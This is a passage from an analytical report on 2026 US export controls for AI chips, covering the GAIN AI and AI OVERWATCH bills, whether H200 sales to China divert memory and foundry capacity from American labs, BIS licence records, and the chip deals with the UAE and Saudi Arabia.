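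The April text also banned exports of the most powerful chips to China, with no end date. The ban started at a TPP of 21,000, the same limit as in the January rule, but at 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. Nvidia therefore couldn't get around the ban by designing a new chip just below the higher limit, as it has done for China in the past.

The bill had changed by July, when Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. His office described an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. For less advanced ones, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports would not undermine American supply or divert global foundry capacity. Nvidia and AMD were lobbying in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

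This time the lobbying seems to have failed. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to put the measure in the final defence bill. By 9 December it was in the House's final version but not yet law, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days.

| | January 2026 rule | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH Act |
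|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for US supply | Exporter | Exporter | Commerce Department |
| Right of first refusal for US buyers | No | Yes | No |
| Without the certificate | Presumption of denial | Denial | No licence |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Removed from the 2025 defence bill | In the final defence bill, not yet passed |

The ban would change little at first, because BIS already reviews Blackwell exports to China under a presumption of denial. The ban would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy for 18 months. For H200-class chips, the effect would depend largely on how carefully the Commerce Department investigated supply before certifying anything.

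### Should American buyers come first by law?

Supporters of giving American buyers legal priority point to the shortage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed GAIN, argued in 2025 that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States couldn't use. Banks presents the idea as putting America first in a race with China. Warren said that American customers, including start-ups, shouldn't have to queue behind China's tech giants, according to ExecutiveGov. FDD Action, a national security lobby group, makes the same case in its endorsement, *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

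The claim that every exported chip means one fewer for American buyers is too strong, since an exported chip may come from unsold stock or from TSMC capacity that phone companies have given up. But the supporters have a good reason for not leaving the decision to Nvidia. If a Chinese buyer offers slightly more than an American one, Nvidia gains by selling to China, even if the American lab falls behind or the chips help China's military.

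Nvidia denies that it shortchanges American customers. If that is true, it should be able to show fairly easily that no American order is waiting. But a rule can burden companies even when none of them is breaking it. Critics, including Nvidia and commentators at the think tanks Brookings and CSIS, warned of paperwork delays, forced disclosure and lost markets.

GAIN's two waiting periods add up to 30 business days, or about six weeks. That is short compared with the time it takes to make an accelerator, and the seller could probably publish the notice while TSMC was still making the chips. The uncertainty could do more harm than the wait, because a foreign buyer might spend months planning a data centre, only for an American company to take its chips at the last moment. An American rival might even request chips it had no intention of buying. The bill requires BIS to write rules for requests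 made in bad faith, but those rules would take time to develop.

The bill says sellers would not have to publish their customers' names, contract terms, delivery dates or prices. This answers most of the objection to disclosure, but the notice still has to include enough detail for an American company to decide whether to buy. Few Chinese companies can afford 100,000 H200s, so competitors could often guess the customer from the quantity alone.

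The argument about lost markets is harder to settle. Its supporters say that if Chinese companies can't rely on American chips, they will buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its products. They also say Nvidia needs foreign revenue to pay for research. This second point is weak during a shortage, because under GAIN an American customer would buy the same chips. It becomes stronger once supply catches up, but the backlog test would then block fewer sales.

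The danger of helping Huawei could long outlast the shortage, because engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia. FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap will grow to 17 times by 2027. If he is right, Chinese labs would lose a lot of computing power by switching, which is what the bill's supporters want.

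Nvidia may not keep its Chinese customers for long, even if it can export to them. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Chinese officials told companies to avoid buying H200s "unless necessary", and suggests Beijing may want to keep demand for Huawei's chips growing. If Beijing intends to replace Nvidia anyway, giving American buyers priority would reduce Nvidia's sales in the meantime but wouldn't be the main reason it lost the market.

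## Does making chips for China leave fewer for American labs?

Because the January rule gives no method for checking whether a sale to China costs American users any chips, the Institute for Progress proposed a test in March 2026 and applied it to Nvidia's H200. The test looks for diversion, which here means an export that reduces or delays the supply of chips to American users. (Export officials also use the word for smuggling, which is a separate problem.)

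An export can divert supply in two ways. Nvidia might send China a finished chip that an American customer would have bought. Or it might make a new chip for China using wafers, memory or packaging that would otherwise have gone into a chip for an American user. Under the test, new production diverts supply only if all three of these statements are true:

1. The Chinese order needs at least one of the same inputs as American orders.
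2. At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
3. Without the Chinese order, the scarce input would have gone into comparable or better chips for American users.

Outsiders can find out fairly well what goes into a chip and which inputs are short. Most of the disagreement is about what Nvidia or TSMC would have done without a Chinese order, which is much harder to know.

### Shared parts and shared equipment

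The Institute for Progress uses the term "unit rivalry" for competition between chips that need exactly the same part. The H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, both use eight-layer stacks of HBM3e, the generation of memory before HBM4, so each stack that goes into an H200 leaves one fewer for B200s. AMD's MI325X and Google's seventh-generation TPU use these stacks too. American users would feel this kind of competition soonest, because Nvidia can move its own supply from one product to another without asking a memory maker to change anything.

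Chips can also compete through capacity rivalry, where they need different parts made on the same equipment. The Institute for Progress applies the term when the chips share roughly 70% or more of that equipment. The H200's processor uses a 4 nm process and Rubin's uses 3 nm, but TSMC says its advanced nodes share 85 to 90% of their tools. SK Hynix and Micron likewise make the memory dies for HBM3e and HBM4 on the same process, though Samsung doesn't. Suppliers have to change their production plans to move capacity between such products, so a short production run for China might end before it affected anyone else.

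The H200 clearly shares inputs with chips for American labs, though packaging is a partial exception. Industry sources told the Institute for Progress that the American firm Amkor was doing most of the packaging of H200s for China, which reduces some of the demand on TSMC's packaging lines. But an American chip designer short of packaging might have wanted Amkor's capacity too.

### Are the inputs scarce, and would Americans have used them?

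There is little doubt that AI chips were scarce in 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had confirmed that their production for the year was sold out. Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. In late 2025, TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google all the packaging it requested through Broadcom.

For the third condition, the Institute for Progress relies partly on the United States having about 75% of the world's AI compute. It also cites reports that Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubins in early March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports. The reported move is the best single piece of evidence, because it comes close to showing what Nvidia does with the capacity when it isn't making chips for China.

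The third condition seems mostly true, but some of the Rubins made with the freed capacity would go to customers outside the United States. The switch would also take months to produce any extra chips, because TSMC can't turn a half-finished H200 wafer into a Rubin. It would have to start new wafers and probably convert some tools.

### Old stock and new production

The Institute for Progress found only weak evidence that selling China the H200s Nvidia already had would take chips from American buyers, but strong evidence that making new ones for China would.

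The main evidence for the finding on old stock is low sales. Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 but only 127,000 in the same quarter a year later, as customers moved to Blackwell. By late 2025 it reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s and unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwells. American companies apparently preferred to wait for the newer chip.

But American customers might have bought more H200s at a lower price. Nvidia was reportedly asking Chinese customers for about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the US were around $30,000 to $34,000. Some large American buyers reportedly paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000. The Institute for Progress defines diversion as occurring if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the Chinese price but couldn't get it. Nobody can determine whether that happened without Nvidia's private order and price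 data.

The unsold stock looks odd given rental prices. The median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. At $4.00, renting out a $27,000 chip continuously would recover its purchase price in about nine months. That estimate ignores electricity, the rest of the server and idle hours, but the chip still looks like a good investment.

Cloud companies may have been short of power and space, and saved what they had for Blackwells, which do more calculations with the same electricity. If so, the chip shortage in late 2025 was a shortage of the newest chips. Alternatively, Nvidia may have been holding some of the stock for China and not trying very hard to sell it in the US. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

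Newly made H200s are different because making them uses inputs that are scarce now, even if no American buyer wants an H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, an earlier Institute for Progress paper (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), made the same point on the condition that supply was constrained, which it clearly was by March 2026.

### How many Blackwells does an H200 cost?

The Institute for Progress calculated the trade-off from memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 uses eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. The computing power the United States loses, divided by what China gains, is therefore

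(75,000 × 4,500) / (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7

The United States loses more computing power than China gains because the same memory goes into a weaker chip, the H200. The Institute for Progress puts the American loss at nearly 2 times China's gain if the H200s displace AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and nearly 2.6 times if they displace Microsoft's Maia 200.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the supply of HBM3e can't grow and that every stack for China comes out of a chip for an American user. Suppose instead that only a fraction f of the stacks would otherwise have gone into B200s for Americans, and that the rest came from extra production or from chips for other countries. The ratio is then 1.7f, so the United States loses more computing power than China gains only if f is above about 59%. If f is 75%, the American share of the world's AI compute, making 100,000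 H200s for China leaves American users with about 56,000 fewer B200s, and the ratio is 1.3.

The calculation also assumes that memory limits chip production. Khan and colleagues note that the H200 has one processor die, while a Blackwell chip like the B200 has two of about the same size. If processor wafers were the limit instead, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would fall to 1.1.

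The memory figure also changes if Nvidia would have made B300s, which use twelve-layer stacks. An H200's six eight-layer stacks contain 48 memory dies and a B300's eight twelve-layer stacks contain 96, so each H200 would use the memory dies of half a B300. The B200 and B300 are about equally fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so the ratio would again be about 1.1. The Institute for Progress's 1.7 is therefore right in one plausible case but looks too high as a general estimate. Even at 1.1, American users lose slightly more than China gains if supply is fixed, so the basic conclusion still holds.

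### Nvidia's denials and the H20 dispute

Nvidia denies that making chips for China leaves fewer for American customers. During the debate over the GAIN AI Act, it said that it never deprives American customers and that the United States had always been its largest market (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*). Soon after Trump approved H200 sales to China, a spokesperson said the sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", according to Reuters reporting reposted in *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips*.

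Even a company that sells most of its chips in the US can delay some American orders by selling the rest abroad. Nvidia's promise about H200s is plausible for the 700,000 it had in stock, but much less plausible for new ones, because Nvidia was telling investors at the same time that it couldn't make enough Blackwells and Rubins.

Nvidia had already had a similar argument over the H20, a much weaker chip it designed for China to comply with earlier export limits. In April 2025 the US government blocked H20 sales. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges?* (2025) summarises reports that Nvidia cancelled its H20 orders and gave up its reserved production slots at TSMC, which then used the lines for other work.

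The government allowed H20 sales to China again in July. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock at the time, and it ordered another 300,000 from TSMC because Chinese demand was strong (Evertiq 2025, citing Reuters). Restarting the supply chain would take about nine months.

Rumours spread that the H20 was using up supply meant for better chips. Notebookcheck traced them partly to an earnings call on which Nvidia said its older chips were sold out. According to TipRanks, Nvidia replied on X that it had more than enough H100s and H200s to fill every order, and that selling the H20 did not affect its other products.

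Nvidia was probably right that selling the H20s in stock wouldn't leave fewer chips for American customers. They were already finished, and few American companies would want a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The 300,000 new H20s, however, would have competed with Blackwell for space on TSMC's 4 nm lines, which were full. Restarting production would have taken nine months, so the new chips couldn't have delayed many American orders in 2025. Nvidia's statement may therefore have been true when it was made, but it might have become false if production had gone ahead.

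The April ban is also useful evidence for the test. When Nvidia stopped making H20s for China, TSMC found other work for the lines fairly quickly. In March 2026, Nvidia also found another use for H200 capacity that had been making chips for China, and it didn't stay idle for long. Neither case shows exactly which customer benefited.

### Do contracts fix production in advance?

Chip designers reserve TSMC's capacity years ahead, and memory makers negotiate volumes and prices about 6 to 12 months in advance. One could therefore argue that a new Chinese order can't change how many chips American users get in the same year.

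The problem with this argument is that most contracts reserve capacity without fixing which chips it will produce. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had $50.3 billion in commitments for manufacturing, supply and capacity in October 2025 but could decide much later which products to make. For example, Nvidia moved capacity from H200s to Rubins.

Which companies would get fewer chips depends largely on Nvidia's contracts with TSMC. If Nvidia makes H200s with capacity it has already booked, it can supply fewer chips to its own Blackwell and Rubin customers, which include every major American cloud company and frontier lab. If it gets extra capacity from TSMC, Google, Amazon or AMD could get fewer chips instead. Because TSMC had little spare capacity to sell in 2026, Nvidia's own customers were probably most at risk of losing supply, especially xAI.

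### Would phones and gaming cards take the loss instead?

TSMC could also meet a Chinese order by making fewer phone chips. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that if Apple were the customer that got fewer chips, this would hurt people buying iPhones and Macs rather than AI labs.

Nvidia has already prioritized AI chips over gaming cards. It reportedly cancelled all new gaming GPU releases for 2026, the first such gap in nearly 30 years, and planned to cut production of some existing models by 30 to 40% to free memory for AI chips.

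Even after these cuts to gaming and phones, AI companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, so a Chinese order could still leave fewer for American labs. If Nvidia cancelled an H200 order in that situation, it would probably use the memory for another AI chip, not for gaming cards. A Chinese order takes supply from phones or gaming only if it causes cuts there that wouldn't have happened anyway. That is possible for processor wafers, because phone makers still use a lot of them. It is much less likely for finished HBM stacks, which have hardly any buyers outside AI.

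### Could sales to China pay for more capacity?

A more hopeful argument is that exports increase supply in the long run. More customers bring more revenue and more certain demand, which should encourage suppliers to build more fabs. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a broader case for exports in April 2026, when he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

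TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put Chinese demand at $40–50 billion if supply were unlimited, but very little of that money would reach TSMC. At Epoch AI's wafer price of $18,500 and about 42 single-die accelerators per wafer, the processor in an H200 costs around $440. Two million H200s would bring Nvidia about $54 billion at the reported price, while TSMC would earn less than $1 billion from the wafers. Memory makers would get considerably more, and Nvidia could use some of its profits to pay suppliers in advance.

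Even then, money wouldn't do much about the current shortage, because TSMC is short of tools and finished fabs. TechInsights expected that, in the meantime, the extra Chinese demand would compete directly with demand from existing customers and might allow Nvidia to raise its prices.

The argument that exports add to chip supply is stronger for the years after the shortage. If Chinese companies would keep buying chips after American demand fell, an extra fab would be less risky for TSMC. But TSMC would need to trust that those sales would continue, and no cautious manufacturer would build a fab based on such orders after Washington's reversals over the H20 and Beijing's limits on the H200. Exports could eventually add to supply, but there is no sign that H200 sales did so in 2026.

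### What happened to the H200 in 2026

By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, about three times Nvidia's stock. Huang said Nvidia had restarted its supply chain to meet the demand. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then stopped and moved the capacity to Rubin. Later that month, Huang said production for China was restarting, according to the Institute for Progress.

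The 250,000 new chips contained enough memory for about 188,000 B200s and enough processor silicon for about 125,000. These figures are upper limits on how many B200s American users could have lost because of that batch. The total could be higher, since the number of H200s Nvidia made after the restart is unclear.

BIS was approving licences at the same time. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records covering December 2025 to May 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies asked to export 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). In one December application, Nvidia asked to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent.

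Much of the debate has been about Nvidia's H200, but not all of these chips were Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives a partial breakdown.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
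| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total listed | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The breakdown leaves out about 308,000 chips. Its figures for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD match the company totals in the Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle published as *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

The AMD figures are surprisingly high. The Institute for Progress estimated that the January rule's cap would allow only about 30,000 MI325Xs, and each of the four AMD approvals in the table is for more than twice that number. Perhaps AMD sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than outsiders thought, or BIS expected AMD to stop shipping when it reached the cap. If neither is true, BIS approved more AMD chips than its rule allowed.

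Approval led to few deliveries. The records list the approved chips as not shipped. Shepardson and Freifeld noted that by May, about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy Nvidia's H200s, but none had arrived. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "trivial" number had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

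By then, Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips where possible to run their models. Reuters cited that report in a November story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

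Reuters' sources said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Demand was strong, and a server with eight H200s was selling on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per GPU, including a share of the rest of the server.

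### How many H200s did Nvidia sell?

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H200.) She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them, in remarks that Reuters reported and that ran as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price,

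$2.4 billion / $27,000 ≈ 89,000 H200s

At $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would amount to 120,000 chips, or about 69,000 at $35,000 each. The number could be lower if the $2.4 billion includes networking equipment or complete servers. Hopper sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

An estimate of 89,000 chips fits reasonably well with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but not with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, those would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales. They can't have arrived much earlier, because Kessler's statement in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

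The licence records make the 600,000 figure look even stranger. If at least 300,000 of the chips approved by May were AMD's, Nvidia had permission to sell at most about 580,000 by then. BIS approved some more buyers afterwards. But for the figure to be right, Nvidia or its partners would have had to take just four months to send Hong Kong nearly all the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell, while recording few of them as sales.

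That is possible if Nvidia still owned the chips while they waited for import approval. Reuters also had only two sources for the number, who may have been counting orders or chips on their way to Hong Kong. There was probably a large stockpile, but the 600,000 figure is uncertain.

### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also left the chips out of its sales forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Beijing's restrictions may have been reason enough for the halt, but Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had also resigned the week before, and the US government had issued new export rules the previous day, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips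 to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

The halt may not have freed much capacity for American users. Nvidia had little reason to make more H200s because it had hundreds of thousands of finished ones in storage. If it had already stopped production, ending shipments only changed where the existing chips would go.

Chinese companies have also ordered large numbers of a weaker chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, for over $35 billion, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. These cards need processor wafers, but if they use ordinary graphics memory, as Nvidia's earlier workstation cards did, they don't compete with accelerators for HBM or CoWoS packaging.

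The number of wafers needed depends on the die size, which is assumed here. Three million cards would need about 70,000 wafers with 800 mm² dies and a 70% yield, or about 27,000 with 400 mm² dies and an 80% yield. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly 21,000 needed for 880,000 H200s. If TSMC makes the cards on its 4 nm lines, they could take more wafers from Blackwell than the H200 did. Policymakers who consider only the most powerful chips could overlook this effect on supply.

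### What idle chips do to a US–China contest

When Nvidia makes a chip for China, American users lose the inputs immediately, but China gains nothing until somebody uses the chip. The H200s in Hong Kong had used up those inputs without yet benefiting China, because nobody was using them. They therefore don't fit the common description of chip exports as a contest in which every chip China gets is one that America loses.

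| Source of the H200 | Where it ends up | American loss | Chinese gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stock no American wanted | Running in China | None | One H200 |
| Old stock no American wanted | In storage | None | None |
| New production | Running in China | Up to 0.75 of a B200 | One H200 |
| New production | In storage | Up to 0.75 of a B200 | None |

A new H200 that sits in storage is the worst result for the world's supply of compute, because making it used up memory and silicon and neither country benefits. Someone who cares mainly about America's lead over China might still prefer that to a chip running in China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that exporting about 890,000 H200-class chips would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above what it would otherwise be in 2026. Most of that increase hadn't happened by November. But that doesn't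 help an American lab waiting for Blackwells, which would have been better off if Nvidia hadn't made the new H200s.

It is unclear how many of the idle chips were new. Nvidia started the year with about 700,000 old H200s, and the whole Hong Kong stockpile could have come from those. In that case, the chips in storage would have taken little or no supply from American users. But Nvidia also made at least 250,000 more, which suggests it misjudged how many Beijing would let in. The new chips used scarce memory in early 2026, whether they ended up in Hong Kong, on the mainland or in a warehouse elsewhere.

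Nvidia could still offer the stored chips to American customers. 600,000 H200s have about as much computing power as 264,000 B200s. The H200 came out in 2024, and Khan and colleagues found that AI chips have typically been used to train frontier models for about four years, so the stored chips are losing value. If American cloud companies bought them at around $27,000 each, that would be good evidence that exporting old stock does take chips from American users. If the companies turned them down at that price while still waiting for Blackwells, Nvidia's claim that selling old H200s to China harms nobody in the US would look much stronger.

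## Do chips sent to the Gulf states leave American labs with less?

Whether chips sent to the Gulf leave American labs with less depends mostly on who uses them and on whether the United States had enough power to run them. An American lab is very unlikely ever to use a chip that Nvidia sells to Alibaba, but an American company may run or rent chips sold to the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of energy and money, and they are building data centres partly for American customers.

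### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, leads the group of Emirati and American companies building it. The researcher Lennart Heim, quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk, calculated that 5 gigawatts could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s, or 2 kW per chip.

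The UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025). G42 would keep 20% of them and American companies would get the rest. At that rate, the campus would take five years to fill.

White House AI adviser David Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority" of the computing power. He also said the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large as its own, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

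Saudi Arabia's agreement centred on Humain, a new state-backed AI company. Patel and colleagues reported that Humain planned to install 500 MW each of AMD and Nvidia systems over five years, beginning with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which combine B300 GPUs with an Nvidia CPU. The Council on Foreign Relations column *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) put the possible total for both countries at over a million chips.

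### What Washington has allowed

The first large approvals were much smaller than the announced plans. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its authorisation covered less than 6% of the plan. Elon Musk also announced a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, in partnership with Humain.

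In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, called 35,000 chips modest because a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000. If each GB300 counts as one GPU, the 70,000 authorised chips would have the computing power of about 160,000 H100s. That is under 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

In July 2026, BIS went much further for the UAE with a rule that lets approved buyers import AI chips without a licence, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). They are UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and listed American companies and their UAE subsidiaries. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft,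 OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Saudi Arabia didn't get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences.

BIS wrote that the UAE would get this access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". But sales that need no licence involve no application, so Nvidia doesn't have to promise that American orders will come first, as it must for sales to China. BIS also said in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

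### What was running by December 2026

Most of the planned capacity did not exist yet. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling, so chips may not have been running there. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a separate 100 MW site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

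At 2 kW per chip, 200 MW can power 100,000 accelerators. The real number may be lower, because newer systems use more power. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW, or roughly 3.1 kW per GPU. At that rate, the two buildings would hold about 64,000 GPUs.

Around the end of August, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported that systems in Saudi Arabia with AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers. According to Hancock, the 27,000 Nvidia GPUs were due in stages from the fourth quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

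| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, 500,000 chips a year | 600,000 Nvidia chips, 500 MW of AMD systems |
| Authorised in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain |
| Rules since July 2026 | No licence for approved buyers | Licence still needed |
| Progress by December 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW in commissioning | Some AMD systems running, 27,000 Nvidia GPUs planned |

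It is unclear how many of the 70,000 authorised chips have arrived. In January, the Middle East Institute complained that the government had set no timetable for delivery after approval.

### Who owns, runs and uses a chip in Abu Dhabi?

A chip in China usually has a Chinese owner, operator and user, but in the Gulf these can be three companies from different countries. For example, G42 might buy a GB300, Microsoft might run it as part of its cloud, and OpenAI might rent it.

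A chip's owner earns the rent and decides who gets the chip when the contract ends. The operator controls access to the machine and is responsible for much of its security. The user gets the computing power. An American lab's supply of compute therefore depends on who uses the chips, but the 80/20 split in the UAE agreement describes which companies get them, not whose models run on them.

American labs may not get to use the chips that American companies own in the Gulf. An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi could rent its chips to an Emirati bank, for example. The Middle East Institute expects American companies to use Gulf data centres partly to serve customers in Asia and Africa. Labs could still benefit if those customers are their own. If OpenAI answered its Indian users' questions from Abu Dhabi, it could use more of its chips in Texas for training.

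Emirati companies also own or run chips in the United States, so a sale to one of them doesn't necessarily take a chip out of the country. In May 2025, Core42 had a 10 MW data centre in Texas and a 70 MW campus in New York State, according to Patel and colleagues.

Ownership of the chips could also change without affecting who uses them. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If G42 became a US company, the number of American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi would jump, but American labs might not get any more compute.

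Some Saudi capacity has an American user. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the 84 MW, or about 60%, is for an unnamed US customer. But Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom is Nebius. Nebius is a Dutch company that rents out computing power, so the final users could be almost anywhere.

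The July rule may also affect which labs can use chips in the UAE. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains that every end user, not just the purchaser, has to be on the approved list. Anthropic isn't among the eight companies on that list. If a cloud customer counts as an end user, Anthropic would need its own approval before renting Amazon's licence-free chips in Abu Dhabi. BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't discuss cloud customers.

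### An example with 100,000 chips

American cloud companies are also waiting for the GB300. Each unit sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for other buyers, unless Nvidia can make more.

Suppose Nvidia sends the Gulf 100,000 AI chips that American labs would otherwise have used in the United States, and the chips start running at once. The table shows how many more or fewer running chips the labs have as a result.

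| Share used by US labs in the Gulf | If the chips would have run in the US at once | If they would have waited a year for power: first year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −20,000 | +80,000 | −20,000 |
| 50% | −50,000 | +50,000 | −50,000 |
| 20% | −80,000 | +20,000 | −80,000 |

If American data centres had power ready for the chips sent to the Gulf, American labs lose every chip that somebody else uses there. If the chips would otherwise have sat in a warehouse for a year waiting for power, the labs gain computing capacity during that year, even if they use only 20% of the chips. After that year, the American data centre would have been ready, so the labs lose as many chips as in the first case.

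The total effect depends on how long the chips stay useful. Let u be the share that American labs use in the Gulf, L the chips' useful life in years and D the wait for American power. For 100,000 chips, the labs' gain in chip-years (one chip running for one year) is

G = 100,000 × (uL − (L − D))

The first term is the use the labs get from the chips in the Gulf, and the second is the use they would have had at home. If a chip lasts four years (L = 4), which is typical for frontier training chips, and the wait is one year, the labs gain 20,000 chip-years at 80% but lose 100,000 at 50% and 220,000 at 20%. With no wait, they lose 80,000, 200,000 and 320,000 respectively.

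The labs break even when D = (1 − u)L. If they use 80% of the exported chips, the wait for American power has to be at least 10 months for them not to lose computing. It has to be at least two years if they use 50%, and more than three years if they use 20%. A one-year wait justifies the export only if American labs get at least 75% of the computing.

The example assumes that data centres in the Gulf are ready immediately, which favours the Gulf. If both countries needed a year to prepare data centres, the chips would have three useful years in either place, and the labs would lose 60,000 chip-years even at 80%. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi took about 19 months from announcement to completion.

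It is also harsh because some of the chips, if kept in the United States, would have gone to banks, universities and other companies. If labs would have had only 80% of the chips at home, getting 80% of them in the Gulf would leave the labs no worse off.

### The case that the deals add compute

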